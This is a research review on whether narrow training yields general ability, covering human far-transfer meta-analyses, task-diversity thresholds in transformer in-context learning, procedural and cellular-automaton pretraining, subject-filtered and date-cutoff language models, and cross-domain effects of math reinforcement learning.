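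Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only where two tasks share identical elements. For example, a person who discovers that they tend to guess areas too low can make the same correction for a triangle as for a rectangle. They described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations". This was a broad conclusion to draw from a few people judging areas and marking words, but later and much larger studies have mostly supported it.

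Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. Chess may make people cleverer, or clever people may take up chess, and only experiments can separate the two explanations. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) pooled experiments on children and young adolescents who learned chess, learned music or trained their working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. The outcomes included intelligence, memory, mathematics and literacy. The average benefit was 0.34 standard deviations for chess (equivalent to about five points on an IQ scale), 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working-memory training.

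Most of this benefit disappears when the trained children are compared with an active control group instead of a passive one. A passive group carries on as usual, so the trained children may do better simply because they are excited by something new or expect to improve. An active group does some other activity, which should have a similar effect on motivation.

| Training and outcome | All studies | Passive controls | Active controls |
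|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, far transfer | 0.34 | not given separately | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music, far transfer | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, other memory tasks | not given | 0.46 | 0.44 |

As the last row shows, children who train their working memory get better at other memory tasks, whichever group they are compared with. For far transfer with active controls, the 95% confidence intervals run from −0.07 to 0.12 for music training and from −0.05 to 0.15 for working memory training, so a small benefit remains possible.

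The chess figure is the least reliable, though it looks the most impressive. *Your move* bases it on 24 studies with 2,788 chess pupils and 2,433 controls, and interprets it as a sign that chess skills transfer to schoolwork. But *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* points out that almost all of those studies had designs too weak to support a firm conclusion, and that most lacked an active control group. The evidence on music is better. *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* covers 38 studies and 3,085 participants, and reports an effect of around zero in the studies that used active controls and assigned participants at random.

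Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 14 such meta-analyses with a total of 21,968 participants. They added video games and exergames, which combine a video game with physical exercise, and included adults and older people. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before corrections, and 0.00 once they kept only comparisons with active control groups and adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. Differences in effect between kinds of training were no larger than chance would produce. Gobet and Sala conclude that far-transfer effects do not exist.

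Other researchers disagree. In 2019, 48 specialists in cognitive training argued that pooling programmes makes little sense because each is different. Another team found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups. Gobet and Sala reply that this team counted some studies more than once and mixed near transfer with far transfer. They also want control activities to be mentally demanding and believable as training, a stricter standard than many reviews apply. *Training Willpower* counts 16 meta-analyses, of which ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. However, its far-transfer category includes tests of basic mental skills fairly close to those trained, such as suppressing an automatic response after memory training.

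Newer work has not strengthened the case for far transfer. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* found no evidence that general cognitive training transfers to sport, but it relies partly on an earlier analysis by Sala and colleagues, so it is not fully independent. In older adults with mild cognitive impairment, even near transfer is uncertain. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* pooled six trials with 376 people and found an effect of 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.50.

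Taken together, the studies make large far-transfer effects from this sort of training very unlikely. This undermines one intuition behind the narrow position, that years of chess should strengthen memory, planning and concentration because the game seems to need all three. Research on experts suggests this doesn't happen because a master relies heavily on tens of thousands of familiar arrangements of pieces, which are of no use away from the board. People seem to get better at a narrow task mainly by learning patterns specific to it, much as a language model can lower its loss with shortcuts.

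These experiments do not show that narrow training can never create general ability. A child who takes up chess can already remember and reason, so the game can use those abilities without improving them. A neural network that starts with random weights lacks these abilities and might have to develop them. The training in these experiments was also fairly short, while a program can play millions of games. Finally, the tests measured how well people performed, whereas the more useful sense of general capability is how readily they learn. Thorndike and Woodworth recognized this gap in their own work, writing that practice at one task might fail to improve another and still make a person quicker to improve at it.

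The results also do not show that broader training works better. Chess, music and memory exercises are each narrow, and the experiments did not compare them with a varied programme. Some programmes train several domains at once. Gobet and Sala found too few studies of these to pool their results, and none with convincing evidence of far transfer. This is weak evidence about breadth, because a short course of varied exercises adds almost nothing to the years of varied experience that every participant already had.

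## Small controlled experiments on the variety of training tasks

Researchers choose everything a neural network trains on, so they can change the variety of its tasks while keeping the amount of training the same. The cleanest experiments use tasks so simple that researchers can calculate the best possible answer and compare the network's answer with it.

### Many versions of one problem

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers on linear regression, the problem of working out how an output depends on several inputs. Each task has eight hidden numbers, w₁ to w₈, and the output for an input x₁ to x₈ is

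y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

Each prompt contains up to 16 input-output pairs from one task, and the transformer predicts each output from the examples before it. Its weights stay fixed during prediction, as a language model's do when a user shows it a few translations and asks for another. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew *M* tasks at random, taking each hidden number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Every training prompt used one of those *M* tasks with new inputs and new noise. The main runs used 128 million prompts regardless of *M*, so each task had 2 million prompts when there were 64 tasks and about 3,900 when there were 32,768. After training, they tested the transformer on new tasks drawn from the same distribution. The runs differed in the breadth of their data but had the same narrow objective.

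They compared the transformer with two methods. One, which I will call lookup, treats every new task as one of the *M* training tasks. For each training task it adds up the squared errors *S* that the task would make on the examples, gives the task a weight proportional to exp(−*S* / 2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise, and averages the tasks using those weights. No method has a lower error on the training tasks. The other method, ridge regression, ignores the training tasks and fits the hidden numbers directly to the examples:

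ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their outputs, and the term σ²I pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. No method does better on tasks from the whole distribution.

An example with two hidden numbers shows the difference between lookup and ridge regression. Suppose the only training tasks were A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and σ² is 0.25. A prompt from a new task, (2, 1), shows the input (1, 0) with output 2 and the input (0, 1) with output 1. Task A would have given 1 and 0, so its *S* is (2 − 1)² + (1 − 0)² = 2. Task B would have given 0 and 1, so its *S* is (2 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 4. The weights are e⁻⁴ and e⁻⁸, a ratio of 55 to 1, so lookup estimates the new task as (0.98, 0.02). Ridge regression divides the observed outputs by 1.25 and gets (1.6, 0.8). The table shows what each method predicts for the input (2, 1).

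| Task behind the prompt | Correct answer | Lookup | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, from training | 2 | 1.98 | 1.60 |
| New task (2, 1) | 5 | 1.98 | 4.00 |
| New task, each example shown ten times | 5 | 2.00 | 4.88 |

Lookup performs best on the familiar task. On the new task, it gives the same answer as it would for A, and more examples only push it closer to A.

### The threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like lookup, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. To find where the behaviour switched, Raventós and colleagues trained the transformer on more prompts from the same tasks. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra training made it specialise further, as one would expect, but above the threshold it improved performance on new tasks.

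These figures come from experiments with eight hidden numbers, a noise variance of 0.25 and a transformer with eight layers. A smaller transformer with four layers switched when the number of tasks was somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096. The threshold rose to roughly 32,768 tasks with 16 hidden numbers and roughly 65,536 with 32.

Below the threshold, adding data without adding tasks made the transformer worse at new tasks. This is good evidence that the breadth and amount of data have different effects, at least in this setting.

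The result is also a problem for the idea that optimising one objective hard enough leads to generality. Lookup has the lowest possible training loss, so a transformer that fully minimised its loss would use the less general method. Above the threshold, the transformer generalises because it falls short of that optimum. Perfect prediction of text might still require general ability, as Yudkowsky argues, but a model can predict perfectly on a short list of tasks just by memorising them.

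### Whether the general method lasts

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Lookup fits the training data better, but a network has to store every task to use it. They model the odds that a transformer uses lookup rather than the general method as

log-odds = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

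where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is lookup's advantage in training loss, and ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity, which grows with the number of tasks. The constants γ and α describe how fast the network learns. Early in training the penalty dominates and the network prefers the general method, but the first term keeps growing. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the penalty would make the general method last four times as long. With three fitted constants, the formula predicted the outputs of real transformers almost perfectly on regression and two other kinds of problem.

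Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that a transformer past the threshold only gets closer to ridge regression. In their own runs it also kept getting closer to lookup, and they think it would probably switch to lookup eventually. On this account, more variety in the training tasks mostly delays the switch. They allow that it might never happen if there are so many tasks that the two methods give nearly the same answers.

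Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found signs that a transformer trained on enough different tasks keeps a general method permanently. Their tasks were Markov chains, sequences in which the chance of each next symbol depends only on the current one. The general method is to count which symbols followed the current one earlier in the prompt. When the number of training chains, K, was below a lower threshold, the transformer memorised the chains and never learned the general method properly. Between that threshold and an upper one, K₂, it learned the method and later lost it. The time before the loss grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², so halving the distance to K₂ made the method last about four times as long. Above K₂, Gibson and colleagues expect the method to last indefinitely, because the network can no longer store and retrieve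 the chains reliably. That is plausible, but they infer K₂ partly from a fitted curve, and no finite training run can confirm that the method lasts indefinitely.

If storage sets the limit, a bigger network should need more variety. Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening part of the network made it memorise more. Raventós and colleagues found the same when they enlarged their small transformer, though widening the larger one made no difference. So with a fixed set of tasks, making a network bigger can make it less general.

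### Where theory puts the switch

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the switch for a simplified transformer, using the gap between its error on new tasks and its error on training tasks. With *k* training tasks and *d* hidden numbers per task, in the limit of large *d*, long prompts and plentiful data, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1 − *k*/*d* and reaches zero at *k* = *d*. Intuitively, with fewer than *d* tasks, some directions of variation are missing from the training data.

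For eight hidden numbers, this suggests a switch at about eight tasks, far below the 16,384 that Raventós and colleagues found. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the theory gives the point where the gap between old and new tasks closes in an idealised limit, while Raventós and colleagues measured the point where further training stops favouring lookup. In Lu and colleagues' own tests, full transformers switched at slightly fewer than *d* tasks.

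In both lines of work, the required number of tasks grows roughly in proportion to the number of hidden numbers. Lookup would need exponentially more, since it needs a training task close to every possible new one. This is probably the most encouraging result here for anyone who wants general ability from limited data, because training on a tiny part of the possible tasks can still teach a method for all of them.

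Later theoretical work finds the same basic pattern. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds that error on new tasks rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) finds that more tasks narrowed the accuracy gap between old and new tasks for both learners it compared, but made one of them, a kernel learner, less accurate on the old tasks.

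### Number of tasks and spread of tasks

A large set of training tasks can still have little variety if the tasks are nearly identical. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) separated the number of tasks from their variety by treating each task as a point on a sphere. Each task had ten hidden numbers, scaled so that every task lay at the same distance from the centre. They trained a transformer only on tasks from a cap around one pole, and tested it on tasks all the way to the opposite pole. A cap that extends 90° from the pole covers half the sphere, and one that extends 180° covers all of it.

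Transformers trained on tasks from caps smaller than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap but worse on tasks outside it. With caps of about 120° or larger, they did well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the centre of the cap. When the outputs were noisy, this change happened at about 135°.

The transformer was generalizing to a fairly small part of the sphere, so its success is less impressive than the angle suggests. A 120° cap covers 75% of the surface of an ordinary sphere, but in ten dimensions it covers about 94%, and a 135° cap covers more than 99%. Still, the switch stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions to three, so the share of the surface covered can't be what determines where the switch happens.

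They also trained 480 transformers, varying the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048 and their spread from 15° to 180°. With too few tasks for the area they covered, the transformers failed on new tasks even inside the cap. With many tasks in a small cap, they generalised only inside it. They needed both many tasks and a wide spread to generalise everywhere. When the prompt contained few examples, though, transformers that specialised in a small cap beat ordinary least squares, a general method, on tasks from that cap.

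Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation based on combinations. Suppose every training task lies along either the east–west line or the north–south line. A north-east task never appears in training, but it is a combination of the two. They prove that a simplified transformer, given a long enough prompt, handles any such combination as well as the noise allows. If the new tasks instead tilt out of the space that the training tasks span, by an angle θ, the error becomes

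*q* sin²θ + σ²

where *q* is the number of dimensions in that space. For *q* = 10, a tilt of 30° adds 2.5 to the error. At 90° it adds 10, which is no better than answering zero every time. Experiments with a standard transformer showed the same pattern, also for some curved functions.

This explains a lot, but not the 120° figure. Even a 15° cap contains tasks that can be combined to give every direction in the space, yet transformers trained on such a cap still failed on the far side. Kwon and colleagues' training tasks are also as likely to include a task as its exact opposite, so their set-up has no far side.

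They also found that variety sped up learning. When two groups of tasks had some directions in common, the network learned the common directions first and the rest quickly afterwards. It finished sooner than a network whose tasks covered the same space without being divided into groups. This kind of variety helps because the tasks overlap, much as Soares expects different tasks to teach some of the same lessons.

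More variety is not always better. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, let the training tasks vary a lot in some directions and little in others. Adding training tasks lowered the error when the test tasks matched them well, but sometimes raised it when the match was poor. The researchers also show that the best training tasks are not always drawn from the same distribution as the test tasks. Anyone who argues for breadth therefore needs to specify which kinds of variety matter, not just how many tasks to train on.

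### Agents in generated worlds

Researchers have run similar experiments on RL agents, using programs that generate as many environments as they want. The objective is still narrow, usually a score, but the environments vary. Procgen, a set of 16 video games that OpenAI released in December 2019, generates new levels automatically. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. DeepMind's XLand (2021) varied the rules and goals as well as the layout, and its agents could take part in games they had never played, such as hide-and-seek. Its successor, AdA (2023), added a memory that let an agent work out a new task by trial and error in a few minutes, about as fast as a person.

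More recent work studies which environments to generate. In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) report that agents with bodies, such as robots, still struggle in new environments, even ones structured much like the old ones. They consider it inefficient to generate varied environments without feedback, since many may be too easy to teach the agent anything, and propose adjusting the difficulty to the agent. MAESTRO, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), keeps the levels and opponents against which the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve. In a racing game, this produced tracks with more and more sharp turns. If this approach works as intended, the number of environments will be an even poorer measure of breadth for agents than the number of tasks is for regression.

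The tests have become fairly large. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), which tries to predict from an agent's weights how well it will generalise, trained 3,000 agents on CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. Each agent trained on 20 levels and was tested on 500 new ones, all from CoinRun. Success on these would show that an agent had learned the game and not just its training levels, but that is a much smaller achievement than learning to play a different game.

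### General within one family

The same is true of all these experiments, because their test tasks come from the same family as their training tasks. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this condition explicitly, testing agents on unseen environments "with the same nature as the training tasks", where the necessary skills stay the same. XLand has the broadest family of tasks among these experiments, but its games still share one simulated world and one set of possible actions.

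Models can fail on tasks even slightly outside the family they were trained on. Goddard and colleagues cite studies in which transformers failed at regression when the inputs came from a different distribution than in training, or when the new tasks were orthogonal to the training tasks. They also mostly failed when the kind of formula changed, even after training on varied tasks.

Supporters of broad training can cite these results as evidence that a learner needs many different tasks before it stops memorising. Supporters of narrow training can reply that all 32,768 tasks were regression problems, and that training on them taught a method for solving infinitely many others. Both are right within this family of tasks, but the results don't show whether a learner would transfer what it learned to a different family, which general capability requires.

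The threshold is also hard to apply to language models. In regression, each task is a list of numbers, so researchers can count tasks and measure the angles between them. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is much less clear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure their diversity, so nobody can say how far the web is above or below such a threshold.

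## Experiments that replace or remove part of a language model's training data

Researchers can't count the tasks in a large body of web text, but they can change the text and observe the effect on the model. Some use artificial data for part of the training. Others remove one subject, or everything written after a certain year, and test whether the model can work out what was removed. These experiments keep the usual narrow pretraining objective, predicting the next token, and vary the data.

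### Learning from grids before learning from text

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the states of its neighbours. In Conway's Game of Life, the best-known example, a simple written rule determines whether a cell lives or dies. A neural cellular automaton uses a small neural network as the rule. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Lee, Han and colleagues trained transformers on grids generated by these automata before training them on language.

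Their grids have 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. For every sequence, they fill a grid at random and give the small network random weights, which then stay fixed. The network computes each cell's next state from the current states of the cell and its eight neighbours. Lee and colleagues discard sequences that a standard compression program can shrink to less than half their size, since these are too predictable. They then cut each grid into 2-by-2 patches and treat each of the 10⁴ = 10,000 possible patch patterns as a token, so a grid becomes a row of 36 tokens.

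The transformer learns to predict the next token, much as it would with text. The sequences contain no facts to memorise, so it has to infer each sequence's rule from the earlier grids. The data are narrow in one way, because a single generator produces them all, but they contain many tasks. The 164 million training tokens come in sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, so there are at least 80,000 different rules.

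Lee and colleagues then kept the transformer's weights, except those tied to particular tokens, and trained it on ordinary text, mathematics or code. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters, the warm-up typically lowered final perplexity by 4–6%, and models reached the usual perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. A 6% drop in perplexity lowers the loss by only about 0.06, but the largest run's warm-up used less than 0.2% as many tokens as the 98 billion tokens of text that followed.

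More surprisingly, the grids worked better than ordinary text as warm-up data. Even when Lee and colleagues warmed up a model on 1.6 billion tokens of web text, ten times the amount of grid data, the model that had started on grids finished with a 5% lower perplexity. They suggest that a model learning from text first picks up shallow patterns, such as which words go together, whereas a model learning from grids has to infer rules from the start. This fits the earlier argument that models learn shortcuts first. After training on the grids, the transformer also had 22 times as many attention units that look for an earlier match to the current token as a transformer with random weights. Because the comparison was with an untrained model, it shows that the grids teach this skill, but not whether they teach it better than text does.

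The gains on reasoning tests were uneven. With 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, the share solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts at each, it rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. One programming test showed no reliable improvement.

This is far transfer, since coloured grids and English have almost nothing in common on the surface. Gobet and Sala found no such effect in people, but people already have abilities before training, unlike a transformer with random weights.

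### Sorting, copying and matching brackets

Even simpler data can help. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on the output of short algorithms, such as sorting a list, removing duplicates or combining two sequences. After 2.1 million tokens of this output, a model needed 55% of the usual web text to reach the same loss. On those figures, each token of output replaced about 140 tokens of text. Models needed 67% of the usual data for code and 86% for informal mathematics. The benefit persisted in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, though training on more of the algorithms' output did not always increase it.

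The order of tokens within the warm-up sequences matters. In small tests, warm-up training on nested brackets raised accuracy at finding one item in a long list from about 10% to 98%. When Jiang and colleagues destroyed the pattern by shuffling the tokens in the sequences from the best warm-up for each test, performance fell to its level without any warm-up.

In an earlier paper, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of a transformer hold the benefits of pretraining on procedural data. They trained tiny two-layer transformers to copy sequences, then trained them on the list-searching task. Models that kept all their weights from copying reached 18.8% accuracy. Models that kept only the attention weights reached 99%, with the rest reset before the second task, including the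 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Some of what the models had learned from copying evidently interfered with learning the search task.

The part of the transformer that helps most depends on the data. Jiang and colleagues found that attention layers carried most of the benefit for pure code, while feed-forward layers helped more with natural language. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that keeping feed-forward weights learned from grids made web text harder to learn. The two teams used different data generators, so general skills may not reside in any single part of a transformer.

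Different exercises also taught different skills. Jiang and colleagues combined attention layers trained to remove duplicates with feed-forward layers trained on a cellular automaton. After further training on four small tasks, the combined model averaged 89% accuracy, compared with 81% for the best model that had first trained on a single exercise and 57% for a model that had trained on none. This is modest evidence that breadth helps, even when the exercises contain no knowledge of the world.

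All of these models still needed the later training, because a transformer that has seen only grids has not learned any words. The abstract data make learning from broad text faster but do not replace it. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to train almost entirely on artificial data, adding a small, carefully chosen collection of text, but they leave open whether this would work. In their tests with ten or more cell states, the benefit peaked at a moderate amount of grid data, so generating more is unlikely to be enough.

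### Single reasoning tasks in isolation

Warm-up data come before a model has learned any language. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, tested what artificial tasks add afterwards. They built 50 generators of problems in logic, planning, mathematics and code, but their largest study of isolated tasks used 95 tasks from an older collection called Reasoning Gym. Each run continued training a pretrained model for 300 steps, with one task mixed into ordinary text and instructions. They compared it with a run without the task, using

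improvement = 100 × (1 − L_with / L_without)

where each L is the loss on the correct answers to a test. If the loss fell from 2.0 to 1.9, for example, the improvement would be 5%.

A model with 360 million parameters mastered only six of the 95 tasks, scoring at least 90%, and scored 5% or less on 45. Tasks the models barely learned generally did little to improve their results on other reasoning tests. Partly learned tasks helped most, improving results by about half a standard deviation more than mastered tasks did, though the uncertainty ranges from roughly no difference to almost a full standard deviation.

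Sileo and colleagues suggest that mastering a task may only mean learning a small range of possible answers. That would count against the idea that perfecting one narrow task produces general skill. But the evidence is thin, because the models mastered few tasks and were trained only briefly. They had also already learned from broad text, so some of the improvement may come from training that drew out skills they already had.

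Grid and board puzzles did worst. They often combine a long description with either a very short answer or a full written solution. Length explained nearly all of the harm to the models' prediction of web text, but little of the weakness on reasoning tests. Sudoku and similar puzzles still helped little after Sileo and colleagues allowed for length. They attribute this to a mismatch between those puzzles and the tests, since they found no general failure of spatial reasoning.

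Sileo and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on only the 50 Reasoning Gym tasks that had looked best individually. It improved on one logic test but did worse on most other tests than a model trained on the full collection. So a task can be worth including even if it looks unimpressive alone. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of breadth, because they chose the 50 tasks using a different, smaller model and a different test.

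When the researchers used the sort of abstract sequences that Jiang and colleagues had tried, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on a reading test that requires calculation fell from 33.1 to 31.3. The researchers' own, more varied problems raised it to 41.7. Exercises that help a model at the start of training may help little once it has learned from text.

### Taking out one subject

Removing part of a model's training data can also test how much the breadth of that data matters. A model with general ability might fill the gap by reasoning from the data that remains.

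In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that anyone could download but that knew little about biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. For the filtered models, they removed about 8% of the documents in the main collection, those containing at least two terms from a list. These models trained on 550 billion tokens, as many as the unfiltered one, so the experiment changed the range of the data but not the amount.

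Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% correct on the standard four-option test of the removed topic, so O'Brien and colleagues also had the models rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. Their results on other subjects and on common sense showed no apparent decline.

The filtered models' general ability had not made up for the missing training data, but many of the questions ask what particular experiments found, which a model cannot work out by reasoning. The filtered models did well when they received a passage containing the answer, so they could still use facts they had not learned in training.

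Medicine is a better test because a good reasoner could derive some of it from biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data but kept biology, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, they deleted only individual medical words and phrases from documents. Their largest models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

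Larger filtered models predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but they improved much more slowly than they would have with medical data. A model trained on unfiltered text needed about one seven-thousandth of the computation to match the largest filtered model's loss on medical text, though the difference was less extreme for smaller models. Even the largest model was small by current standards, so a model far better at reasoning might recover more of what the filtering removed.

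If a model seems to know a subject that was filtered out of its training data, it may have learned it from traces left in the data. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

A fairer test of general capability may be how easily a filtered model later learns the missing subject. Learning was slow in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, where filtered models remained resistant after 10,000 steps of training on some 300 million tokens about the removed topic. Actively suppressing a subject hinders later learning more than leaving it out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted pretraining on filtered text with steps designed to raise the loss on medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained only on filtered text.

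These results fit a simple version of the breadth position, that a model needs text on a subject to know that subject. They give less support to the stronger claim that every subject contributes to general ability, since removing one did no measurable harm to the others. However, a small loss would be hard to detect, and both teams left most subjects in the training data. A more direct test would keep the amount of text fixed and remove one subject after another until only a few remained.

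### Models that know nothing after a certain year

Training a model only on text from before a cut-off date removes part of every subject at once. Historians and economists want such models because a modern model's training data includes how events turned out. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost all of them from books in Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model trained on text from before 1931, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models with a cut-off of 1918.

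Luo and colleagues compared several historical models with modern ones on multiple-choice tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would result in about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
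| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

A model can clearly learn some general skill from old text, but TypewriterLM does no better than GPT-2 XL, which has about a fifth as many parameters. TypewriterLM's training data are less varied than the web, but they are also scarce and full of scanning errors, and the tests use modern language. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the breadth of the data.

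The cut-offs don't exclude all later text either. Scanned books often contain later additions, such as library notes. Luo and colleagues measured how improbable descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025 were under each model. Under historical models, events after the cut-off were more improbable, as expected, while a modern model showed little change. But Talkie could still name the American president in 1936, which is after its cut-off.

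### Deriving general relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, who expects AGI within three years, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) calls this the Einstein Test. Hassabis presented the idea in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. The training data would be broad but would leave out the discovery, so the test addresses the question Byrnes raised about mathematicians, who can go beyond everything they have inherited.

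Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. He gave it descriptions of experimental findings, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its outputs described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. According to 张, the model mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of old physics books without grasping how the phenomena were connected.

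Levine and colleagues wanted to see whether their model could predict later scientific results, but it sometimes gave answers that dated from the 1950s. A correct prediction would be weak evidence unless developers could rule out such leaks of later information. Failure by a small model is also weak evidence, since GPT-1900 in the table couldn't answer the harder school science questions. Making the models much larger will be hard, because leading models train on trillions of tokens and Luo and colleagues collected only 54 billion from before 1914.

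An experiment with artificial data avoids the problem of leaks. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model of orbital mechanics on many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned from them, but it produced different laws of gravity for different systems, and each was wrong. In this case, narrow data did not lead the model to the one simple rule that covered every system.

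Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind goes further in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), arguing that language models can generalise from data and prove theorems but cannot invent the premises of a theory like general relativity, for which Einstein had very little data. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one historical case. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan considers the result a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. The disproof still built on ideas from the existing mathematical literature, so it doesn't settle what a model could discover if its training data stopped in 1911.

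## Reinforcement learning in one domain and its effects on others

When a pretrained model gets better at other subjects after RL on mathematics alone, the training may have taught it new skills or only elicited skills it already had.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, a base model, and Google's Gemma 3 12B, which had already been trained to follow instructions. They trained both on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, and training made the answers with correct final results more likely. The table gives percentage scores before and after training.

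| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
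| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Of the 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four. On eight of the 14, one model improved and the other got worse after identical training. Success in mathematics was therefore a poor predictor of results on the other tests. The models differ in maker, size and earlier training, so the experiment can't show which of these differences affected the results.

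Some of the largest changes probably have little to do with reasoning. CoQA compares the words of a model's answer with those of a short reference answer, so a model that rambles scores badly. Qwen's rise from 12% to 54% seems to come more from answering plainly than from understanding the passages better. Losses can be superficial too. On a ToolUse task to find five facts about axolotls, the original Qwen model made one correct tool call. After the mathematics training, it made the same call, but then invented the next part of the exchange and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong.

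Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen on the same mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems, again for 200 steps. Planning reached 72.1%, and CodeContests rose to 30.2%, as expected. AIME 2024 rose too, to 46.2%, compared with 33.1% after mathematics alone. A little more variety seems to have helped even in mathematics, though RL runs are noisy and another run might show a smaller gap. Qwen's scores recovered partly or fully on four of the six tests where they had fallen after mathematics alone, but fell slightly further on tool use, to 20.6%, and instruction following, to 56.7%.

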